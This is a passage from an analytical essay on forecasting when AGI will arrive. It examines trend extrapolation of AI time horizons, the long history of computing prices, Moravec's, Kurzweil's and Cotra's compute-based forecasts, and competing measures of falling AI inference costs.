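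The choice of starting date matters just as much. Counting from 2017, which Alexander also considers, lowers the chance that the trend ends within two years to 18%. But he says the count should start when the trend last changed shape. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, finds that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have since grown about tenfold a year. If the present trend began in 2024, it was about two years old when Alexander wrote, and his rule gives a 50% chance that it changes within another two. That 50% includes the chance that progress speeds up, because the rule doesn't give the direction of the change.

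### What a causal account would include

Others object to extending any trend without knowing its cause. Schubert (2026) argues in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that people who distrust speculation should now take shorter AGI timelines seriously, because AI's measured abilities and revenue are growing so fast. He thinks anyone who expects very long timelines has to explain why this growth will slow dramatically.

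Yarrow Bouchard, replying to Schubert, calls extrapolation without a causal explanation "mysticism". Nobody predicts that an accelerating car will eventually exceed the speed of light, because we know what limits cars. Investors also can't profit just by extrapolating from last year's share prices. Bouchard quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says that predicting a trend will continue without a precise account of its cause amounts to saying that "a wizard did it".

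Deutsch and Bouchard are right that a trend line explains nothing, but it can still predict, as Farmer and Lafond's price hindcasts did for many technologies. AI's time horizons are a single series only a few years long, so forecasters have much less evidence that extrapolating them works. Bouchard's objection applies equally to predictions of a plateau, because fitting a sigmoid to the same points doesn't explain why AI progress should stop.

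The airspeed record shows how a steady trend can hide a series of separate technologies. By Alexander's account, propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved until they neared their limits and were then replaced by a better type. The record stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology. An engineer who knew only the limits of propellers would have predicted a plateau too early, and someone who knew only the overall trend would have missed the plateau when it came. A forecaster needed to know what engines were possible and whether anyone would pay for them.

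A comparable account for AI would include the growth of training compute and whether money, chips or electricity will limit it. It would also need to assess algorithmic progress (improvements that get more ability from the same computation), whether researchers can keep finding suitable training data, and how much AI itself speeds up research. Makrehchi suggests checks of this kind in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), such as whether simple scaling models keep predicting performance and whether computing, energy and data remain limiting factors.

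*METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning will by then take up a sizeable share of spending on computation. Suppose total computation grows fourfold a year, while the part used for reinforcement learning starts at 4% of the total and grows tenfold a year. Its share rises to 10% after one year, 25% after two and 63% after three. The share can't exceed 100%, so soon afterwards computation for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. If rapid growth in reinforcement learning caused the recent acceleration, the time horizon should then grow more slowly too.

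This forecast is useful because we would learn something if it were wrong. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year after reinforcement learning takes up most of the computation, something else must be driving progress. The post still gives a median of about three years to AGI, so a forecaster can expect both a slowdown and short timelines.

### When trends speed up

A trend can also speed up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Its analysis *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Another Epoch analysis, published in September 2026, puts the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024. The rate seems to have increased once and then stayed roughly constant.

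METR's data show a similar change. According to Naam, five points on Epoch's index correspond to about one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At the earlier rate of about eight points a year, the horizon would double every seven or eight months, and at 15 points a year it would double every four months. Those figures are close to METR's doubling times before and after the change. This agreement makes it less likely that an error in one measure explains the change, although both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score.

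Someone who extended the pre-2024 trend would have underestimated progress over the next two years, and may not have noticed for some time. After one year, doubling every four months gives horizons only about 2.4 times as long as doubling every seven months, while the range for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon alone spans a factor of 13. After two years, the gap grows to a factor of six, which is easier to see across several models.

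A one-time jump in progress and a lasting increase in its rate are also hard to tell apart at first, but they affect the timeline differently. If AGI is ten years away on the old trend, a jump worth one year of progress shortens the wait to nine years, while a lasting doubling of the rate shortens it to five.

METR faced this problem in its study of Anthropic. According to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study found that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. If only public models are counted, a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview fits the data about as well as a lasting increase in pace. Zvi argues that including Anthropic's unreleased models rules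 out the one-time jump.

The cause is still disputed. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to its catching up with the leading companies. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. If spending is the cause, progress should slow when spending does. If AI is speeding up its own development, each improvement could help produce the next, and the trend could keep getting steeper. Readers can't determine the cause from METR's public report, because Anthropic had key evidence redacted, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

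Specialists did not expect this acceleration. According to Zvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) concludes from recent results on AI tests that the median expert is also substantially underestimating progress. Those experts should raise their forecasts of test scores, but how much earlier they should expect AGI depends on how well the tests represent the work that AGI would have to do.

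## Can the falling price of computing be turned into a date for AGI?

Since the 1970s, forecasters have tried to predict when AGI will arrive by working out when someone could afford the computing it needs. They use computing because its price record goes back more than a century and it can be measured in operations per second, while tests of AI ability go back only a few years and have no agreed scale.

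### What computing has cost since 1850

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compiles prices and speeds for 253 computing devices. It measures speed relative to a person calculating by hand, who can add two five-digit numbers in about seven seconds and multiply them in about 80. From 1850 to 2006, the inflation-adjusted price of a given amount of computing fell by a factor of about seven trillion.

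Nearly all of that fall came after about 1944, when the first electronic computers were appearing. Until then, computing had improved by around 3% a year, about as fast as productivity in the whole economy. Nordhaus estimates that the price fell by 31% a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 47% a year after that (37% and 64% as logarithmic rates, the form Nordhaus uses). The table breaks the period down further and adds an estimate by Epoch AI for AI chips.

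| Period | Yearly fall in price (logs) | Time for the price to halve | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 15 years |
| 1955–1965 | 0.43 | 1.6 years | 16 years |
| 1965–1975 | 0.36 | 1.9 years | 19 years |
| 1975–1985 | 0.22 | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.74 | 0.9 years | 9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 11 years |
| AI chips, 2023–2025 | 0.40 | 1.7 years | 17 years |

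A forecaster in 1985 who extended the previous decade's rate of price decline would have expected computing to become nine times cheaper by 1995. According to Nordhaus's trend, it became almost 1,700 times cheaper. Nordhaus could not explain why progress had slowed before 1985.

The choice of price index matters too. In the 1990s and early 2000s, US government indices for computers fell by 18% to 31% a year, while Nordhaus's fell by about 58%. Part of the gap arises because a computer contains more than a processor, and the other parts were probably getting cheaper more slowly. In late 2005, for example, an $809 Dell computer contained a $218 Intel processor. A thousandfold fall takes 12 years at Nordhaus's rate and 22 at the fastest official rate.

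Epoch AI measures the performance per dollar of AI chips by dividing the combined peak speed of all the chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them. This measure rose by 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then by nearly 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A thousandfold improvement would take more than a century at the slower pace and about ten years at the faster one. These figures use the speeds on the manufacturers' specification sheets, which real programs rarely reach.

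### Moravec's thousand-dollar brain

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing capacity from that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, knew that vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point in an image. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so a computer would need a billion instructions a second to match it. Since the whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, he concluded that matching the brain would take $10^{14}$ instructions a second.

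Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialised chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at $3 \times 10^{12}$ instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This is weak support, because Moravec had no independent evidence for that efficiency.

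Moravec then argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, which he took to mean a price of about $1,000 for the "brain". Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. At that rate, he expected suitable machines in the 2020s.

Moravec's price forecast has held up well over almost thirty years. Grace (2015) found that computing cost about three times as much as his graph implied for that year, which she considered fairly consistent with it. At the end of 2025, the average AI chip performed $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ bit-operations a second per dollar, according to Epoch AI. Dividing by 16 for calculations on 16-bit numbers gives about $9 \times 10^{13}$ operations a second for $1,000, close to Moravec's threshold. The match is partly luck, since these chips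 cost tens of thousands of dollars each and a 16-bit operation isn't the same as one of his instructions.

His older forecasts had been less steady. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how they changed.

| When he made the forecast | Operations per second needed | Who or what would supply them | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | $10^{12}$ | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
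| End of the 1970s | $10^{12}$ | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | $10^{13}$ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| Late 1990s | $10^{14}$ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

In a 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he was still suggesting that machines might equal humans within the next decade.

Between 1974 and the late 1990s, Moravec's threshold rose a hundredfold. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, that adds 13 years to the forecast. Over the same period, the budget he assumed fell from billions of dollars to $1,000, a factor of more than a million, which adds at least 40 years. Most of the delay therefore came from the smaller budget.

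Moravec was wrong to doubt that anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one human when there were already millions of inexpensive humans. AI companies now spend far more than that on training a single model. They do so because, as Moravec noted in the same paper, a robot's training can be copied to any number of other robots, and an expensive training run is worthwhile if millions of people use the result.

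### Kurzweil's higher threshold

Ray Kurzweil applied the same method in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), with a larger estimate of the brain's computing capacity. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations a second. Assuming that capacity would double every year, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he lowered the threshold to $10^{16}$ and kept roughly the same date for the hardware. In both books, he expected machines to match human intelligence by about 2029.

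The price of computing has not fallen fast enough to meet Kurzweil's hardware date. At the end of 2025, $1,000 worth of AI chips would have needed to be about 110 times as powerful to reach his lower threshold and about 230 times as powerful to reach his higher one. If computing per dollar grows 49% a year, chips would reach those levels in about 2037 and 2039. Kurzweil's date is almost two decades too early by the same price record that makes Moravec's forecast look accurate, mainly because Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 100 to 200 times Moravec's.

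His date for human-level AI could still prove right, but the price of a personal computer would have had little to do with when AGI arrived. The first AGI doesn't have to run on a $1,000 computer, and a company willing to spend $1 billion could have had the necessary hardware long ago.

### Cotra's Bio Anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when a computer would be able to *run* something like a brain. In her 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy asked instead when someone could afford to *train* a transformative AI model, one with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Her target is not quite AGI, although most commentators treat it as such.

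Cotra had no direct way of knowing how much training compute such a model would need, so she used several biological comparisons, or anchors. One was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. Others were estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as the brain. These estimates depended on whether the model had to learn from tasks lasting seconds or years, since longer tasks require more computation for each piece of feedback. The largest anchor was the computation performed by all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, most of it in nematode worms. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one probability distribution.

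She then projected the supply of what forecasters call effective compute:

$$E(t) = S(t) \times P(t) \times A(t)$$

$S$ is the money spent on a training run, $P$ is the computation a dollar buys, and $A$ measures the efficiency of the algorithms. If researchers find a method that needs half as much computation for the same result, $A$ doubles. The forecast date is when $E$ reaches the required level.

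Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) reviews Cotra's forecast. GPT-3, the most advanced model when Cotra wrote, had taken about $10^{23}$ operations to train. Alexander puts the requirement about twelve orders of magnitude higher, which places the middle of Cotra's range near $10^{35}$ operations with 2020 algorithms. By his account, Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. The median date was around 2052, and Schubert notes that the dates varied by several decades depending on the anchor.

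Nobody can score the 2052 forecast yet, because AGI could still arrive then. But Alexander says that most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and in 2022 Cotra moved her date to 2040. In her original model, the chance of AGI arriving by today's median forecast was less than 10%.

### How much a wrong threshold matters

If the estimate of the computing needed for AGI is too high by a factor of $k$, the predicted date will be $\ln k / \ln g$ years too late, where $g$ is the factor by which available computing grows each year. When computing per dollar doubles every two years, a tenfold overestimate makes the date about 6.6 years too late. But training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, the same error moves the date by only 1.4 years.

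| Quantity | Yearly growth | Shift from a tenfold error | Shift from a millionfold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, doubling every two years | 1.41× | 6.6 years | 40 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 5.8 years | 35 years |
| Training compute | 5× | 1.4 years | 8.6 years |
| Effective compute, on Alexander's figures | 10.7× | 1.0 year | 5.8 years |

If estimates of how much computing AGI needs are uncertain by a factor of a million, chip prices are almost useless for predicting when it will arrive. But with training compute growing fivefold a year, the same uncertainty spreads the forecast over less than a decade.

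Most of that faster growth comes from spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation each year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the measured growth in training compute. On a log scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the total. A forecast based only on chip prices would have missed most of the growth since 2020.

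Spending can't keep rising like this for long. At the same rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $525 billion in five years and $79 trillion in nine, more than twice what the American economy produces in a year. Chip supply is another limit. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, while the computation used in the largest training runs is growing 5-fold. If the largest run now used 3% of a quarter's supply, the largest run in five years would need 96%.

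Once spending levels off, errors in the threshold again move the forecast date by years. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year until the end of 2030, which Epoch AI thinks likely, and that only chip prices improve after that. If AGI needs 1,000 times the training compute of late 2026, it becomes affordable in early 2032. If it needs 10,000 times as much, the date is late 2037, and at 100,000 times it is 2043. Better algorithms would shorten these waits. Still, a fairly small disagreement about the threshold can lead one forecaster to expect AGI during the spending boom and another to expect it long afterwards.

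### Does the brain tell us what AI needs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AGI for more than two decades, rejected this approach in 2021. He argued that engineers won't build AI the way evolution built the brain, so the amount of computation the brain uses doesn't tell us how much AI will use. He added that no one would forecast that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, even though the brain runs on about that much power.

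The history of these estimates supports him. Moravec raised his threshold a hundredfold, the last tenfold because he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. Both methods are reasonable, but their results differ by more than the error in the price trend over several years.

To convert the brain's computation into a figure for AI, Cotra had to judge how efficient the machine learning methods of 2020 were compared with the brain. She estimated that they were about 300 times less efficient, give or take a factor of ten. The comparisons behind this estimate included dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. *Astral Codex Ten*'s *Open Thread 422* relays an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, who points out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they hardly reflect the state of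 AI in 2020.

Cotra's method offers some protection against such errors because it doesn't rely on any single anchor. Alexander finds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Using only the anchor he considers most plausible, a brain-sized model that learns from tasks lasting hours to days, would hardly change the result, though he admits that this may have been luck. Averaging helps if the anchors are scattered around the right answer, but there is no reason to expect that if the brain is irrelevant to what AI needs.

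Alexander also argues, in defence of Cotra's forecast, that AI has improved much as she expected, through more computation and steadily better algorithms. Yudkowsky had predicted a new method that no measure of algorithmic progress could capture, just as no amount of money would have bought a working aeroplane in 1900. Alexander thinks that hasn't happened. He counts the reasoning models of 2024 as a real change, but one too small to overturn a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude.

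This is good evidence that effective compute is worth tracking. It doesn't show that Cotra correctly estimated how much AGI would require, because no one has yet built AGI and measured the computation it took.

Yudkowsky also had an argument for earlier dates that doesn't depend on the brain. For AGI to arrive as late as the 2050s, existing methods would have to take that long to succeed, and researchers would have to spend thirty years failing to find anything better. Alexander considers this reasoning basically right, though he thinks existing methods are the ones succeeding. The argument makes a distant date less likely, but it doesn't show which nearer date to expect.

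### The parameter that failed

Alexander traces most of Cotra's error to algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, while he puts the actual improvement at about 200%, based on later estimates by Epoch AI. Her assumptions about spending and the price of computing were much closer. Effective compute has therefore grown about 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold her assumptions implied. On a log scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the difference.

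Cotra warned that she had done very little research on this part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise a model that no one has trained yet. Alexander says later work found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image test was easy.

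A simple calculation shows the effect. The table starts in 2020 and asks when effective compute would have grown by twelve orders of magnitude.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 3.6× | 2042 |
| Algorithms improve by 68% a year | 4.7× | 2038 |
| Algorithms improve by 200% a year | 8.3× | 2033 |
| All of the later estimates | 10.7× | 2032 |

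In this calculation, the original assumptions give 2042, ten years before Cotra's median, partly because she expected spending growth to slow after an initial surge. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress removes most of the error. Using the image study's rate without adjustment would have removed much less of it.

In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Bio Anchors to include AI speeding up its own development, which brought the median forward to 2043. Alexander also cites a later update by John Crox, who put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model and got a date of about 2030. But Crox also cut the estimate of the computation needed for full automation almost ten-thousandfold, because he judged that the AI of 2024 could already automate a small share of AI research. Without that cut, faster growth moved the date only to late 2034. The model's agreement with today's forecasts therefore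 depends partly on the new estimate, which is as uncertain as the old one.

Two critics questioned Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly objected that her model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue, but added that the forecast relied on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who had two more years of data than Cotra, predicted faster algorithmic progress. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices. Using a range for each would have given early dates a higher probability.

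A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that the error may have had a social cause. If a date in the 2050s sounded respectable in 2020 and one in the 2030s didn't, a forecaster might unconsciously have adjusted other assumptions to offset a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander replies that Cotra had only one usable study, so she had little freedom to choose. The commenter points out that when Cotra shortened her timeline in 2022, she made about five changes to the model, none of which was simply to raise the rate of algorithmic progress. Reasonable versions of the model could therefore have produced earlier dates. This shows that the published median depended on many judgements besides the measured trends, though it doesn't show that social pressure influenced her.

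### What the price of computing can date

Computers passed Moravec's threshold long ago for anyone with enough money, but the companies that own the largest machines still don't have AGI. According to Nordhaus, IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer reached $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second in November 2006, almost three times Moravec's estimate for the brain. By Epoch AI's count, the largest AI data centre now has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second, so the data centre has roughly 15 million times the computing power that Moravec estimated for the brain.

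So either the threshold is far too low, or hardware this powerful isn't enough by itself. Moravec seems to have expected a long delay between the hardware and the intelligence. In *Rise of the Robots*, he wrote that machines running at his threshold would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, more than twenty years after he expected them to become cheap.

Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held a more extreme view. Moravec recalls him arguing that the computers of the early 1970s were already fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. If he was right, the price of computing can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive. The success of large training runs since 2020 is strong evidence against his view, because the methods that made AI useful would have been unaffordable on earlier hardware.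 But it doesn't show that the next large increase in computation will be enough for AGI.

Bio Anchors is a more plausible estimate than Moravec's of how much computation would be enough for AGI, because it includes the computation needed for learning as well as for running the result. People can also check its prediction fairly soon. At 10.7-fold a year, effective compute has grown by about six orders of magnitude since 2020, half the distance to the middle of Cotra's range. If that pace continues, developers will reach the middle by about 2032. If they still don't have AGI then, either the threshold was too low or computation wasn't the only thing missing, and either could be true even if the price trend had continued exactly as projected.

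## What do the falling prices of AI systems show about the date of AGI?

A forecast based on the price of computing needs an estimate of how much computing AGI would take. Using the price of AI seems to avoid that problem, because customers already pay for answers from AI models and can see what the same quality of answer costs each year. Some researchers find that this price falls 13-fold a year, while others studying the same market find that prices fall 7% a year or even rise steeply. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different prices.

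Suppose a law firm uses AI to review contracts. This year the firm can choose between a new top model, which works through each contract at much greater length, and a new small model that is as good as last year's top model.

| | Last year's best | This year's best | This year's small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 | $1 |
| Tokens per review | 20,000 | 400,000 | 20,000 |
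| Cost of one attempt | $0.20 | $0.80 | $0.02 |
| Share of reviews correct | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Cost per correct review | $0.33 | $1.00 | $0.03 |

The new top model's price per token is 80% lower than the old one's. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by 90%, from 20 cents an attempt to 2 cents, while the price of the best performance available has quadrupled. The cost of a completed task, including retries after failures, has tripled if the firm picks the new top model and fallen by 90% if it picks the 2-cent model. If the firm chooses the new top model and sends it three times as many contracts, its bill grows twelvefold.

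Across the market, too, spending seems to have risen while prices fell. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, and that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025.

### Prices per token

Token prices are the easiest to collect, because providers publish them. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, notes that GPT-3 cost $60 per million input tokens in 2020 and that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents in February 2025. That is a 600-fold fall, or nearly fourfold a year, but GPT-3 was the leading model of its day and Gemini 2.0 Flash was a budget model.

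Du also sorted models into three price bands and fitted an exponential decline to each. Prices halved every 1.10 years among models costing less than 50 cents per million tokens, and every 1.55 years among those costing between 50 cents and $5. Du found no usable trend above $5. The fits are loose even in the two cheaper bands, where time explains only 19% and 31% of the variation in log prices. Sorting by price also partly determines the result, because a $2 successor to a top-band model is counted in the middle band, so the price drop doesn't appear in the top band's trend. Du's example of decline in the middle band starts with GPT-4 at $30, far above that band's $5 limit.

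*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models to compare two ways of tracking prices. The first follows each model's own price from month to month, and shows a fall of only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because providers rarely change the price of a model already on sale. The second estimates what a model of given ability would cost in each month, measuring ability by scores on 64 tests, and shows a fall of about 40% a year, with a 95% range of 10% to 59%.

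All of that 40% decline came from better models going on sale at similar prices. The average list price rose slightly. The decline therefore came in steps, and half of it happened in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Zhu found no decline from January to July 2026.

### The price of a fixed score

Most other researchers track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a chosen score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models. Epoch AI used this method for prices per token between April 2023 and March 2025 and, by Zhu's account, found that they fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Epoch AI has since cautioned that those figures don't account for the longer answers of reasoning models. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it writes ten times as many tokens.

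Newer studies therefore measure the cost of answering a whole test question. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), summarizing the work in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, a score of 75% cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

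The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after an AI system first achieves it. It falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that this is because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found a somewhat slower decline. They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest available token prices between April 2024 and November 2025. They estimated how this cost changed over time for models with the same score, keeping only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% range 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). On a benchmark of software repairs,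 the central estimate was a 4.7-fold annual fall, but the data were too sparse to rule out a rise.

The price per token can rise even as the cost of completing the same task falls. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of the problems on a hard mathematics benchmark. The earlier model needed 43 million tokens and the later one 5 million. The total cost fell only about threefold, so the later model's tokens must have been roughly three times as expensive.

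Zhu's 40% a year differs from the 13-fold fall partly because the two figures measure different things. Zhu's index covers the whole market and ignores savings from shorter answers. But even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data became only 1.6 to 2.3 times cheaper per token each year.

Inflated test scores may be another reason for the gap. If newer models have seen the test questions during training, they score higher than their ability warrants, and the price of a given ability seems to fall faster than it does. Zhu found signs of this in six of the ten benchmarks used to link older models with newer ones. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but it cut the annual decline from 59% to 32% in the version of the index that used ability scores without correction. According to Epoch AI, small models trained to imitate larger ones also tend to do disproportionately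 well on benchmarks. The 13-fold figure is probably too high for ability in general, though nobody knows by how much.

### The cost of a finished task

The price that matters to an employer deciding whether to replace a worker is the price of finished work, not of answers to test questions. It includes the cost of failed attempts and of the time someone spends finding them.

There is little evidence on how the price per completed task has changed. In the August abstract of *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu reported that this price had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu withdrew that claim in the November revision and concluded that the data do not establish a decline. The token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The per-task data also covered only 14 of the 87 models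 that Epoch AI's researchers had identified as the cheapest for their performance. The price per task might therefore have fallen quickly without Zhu being able to detect it.

Cost comparisons from a single point in time at least show that the cost of a task depends on much more than token prices. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that analyse data, found that baseline runs cost $8.46 a task with GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with GLM, a Chinese model. Splitting the work among several agents multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4.

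*Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) compared compressed versions of the same models. In some cases, the version that used less energy per token used more per completed task. The median excess in those cases was 66%. In the worst case, that version used 3.5 times as much energy per completed task because it took eight turns per attempt instead of three.

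Total costs fall more slowly when people must check the AI's work. If a lawyer must check every AI review in the law firm's example, at $5 each time, a correct review costs $8.67 with last year's best model, $8.37 with the small model and $7.25 with this year's best. This year's best model costs the most per attempt, but it is the cheapest to use once checking is included because it fails less often. The firm's lowest cost has therefore fallen by 16% in a year, even though the price of fixed performance fell by 90%. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article also expects the cost of finished, checked work to fall far more slowly than 13-fold a year in practice.

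### What the best performance costs

Matching an earlier level of performance gets cheaper over time, but setting a new record tends to cost more. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on their three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. These figures are rough because their samples contain only five to seven record-holders per benchmark.

The main reason is that reasoning models do better the more computation they use on a question, as Epoch AI's Ben Cottier explained in a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. Developers can therefore get a higher score by spending more. OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task to run its o3 model at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, according to Gundlach and colleagues.

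Some of the progress in top scores reflects higher spending. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among the best-value models on the science exam GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast once they held the cost of running the test constant. On mathematics and software, record scores rose just 12% to 14% faster than scores at constant cost. A forecaster who extends a trend in record scores to AGI assumes that spending on each answer will keep growing, at least for abilities like those tested by GPQA Diamond.

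### Chips, algorithms and margins

Technical progress can lower the price of a given level of AI performance by making chips cheaper or by producing algorithms that need less computation, but the price can also fall because providers accept lower profit margins.

Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to separate the causes of falling prices. Many companies compete to offer these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. The researchers treat any faster decline in the rest of the market as a sign of shrinking margins. They then divide the decline for open models by the fall in chip prices, which they take to be 30% a year, and attribute what remains to algorithms.

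| Yearly fall in cost | Science exam | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| From thinner margins | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| From cheaper chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| From better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The factors in each column multiply to give the total. The estimates for algorithms have 90% ranges of 1.5 to 6.8 and 1.4 to 7.9, and they depend on including only the best-value models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, the central estimate was 1.9-fold for mathematics and showed no improvement for science. They also compare their result with an energy study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who found a 3.1-fold gain between 2023 and 2025 after allowing for better hardware, or only about 1.8-fold a year.

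Du attributes nearly all of the decline to software and design, and none of it to chips. But Du's method counts as technology everything that its measured inputs don't explain, which would include falling profit margins. Du's data suggest that margins were sometimes large. OpenAI's o1 cost $15 per million tokens when the Chinese company DeepSeek began selling a rival reasoning model for 55 cents. Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that prices may also be artificially low now because investors are covering AI companies' losses.

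A threefold yearly gain from algorithms would match the figure Alexander used for training when he updated Bio Anchors. Some methods that make an old ability cheaper probably also make a new one possible on the same budget, so falling prices may partly show how fast developers are approaching AGI. But one important source of savings is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one. Distillation needs a model that already has the ability, so it can make AGI cheap only after someone has built it.

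### From first arrival to cheap use

In Moore's formula, cost falls by the same factor every year. If an AI model first performs a task for $1,000 and the price falls tenfold a year, the task costs $100 after one year, $10 after two and $1 after three. Epoch AI gives a similar example, in which an AI that can reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 to run at first, $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

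The time it takes for an AI system's price to fall to a given level depends on how far the price has to fall and how fast it falls, but not on when AI first performed the task. If the price takes three years to fall to one dollar, it will reach one dollar in 2031 if AI first performs the task in 2028, and in 2063 if AI first performs it in 2060. The price trend is the same in both cases, so a forecaster can't use it to judge which date is more likely.

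The rate matters a good deal for the wait, as the table shows for a fall from $1,000 to $1.

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, tokens at equal ability | 1.7-fold | 13.5 years |
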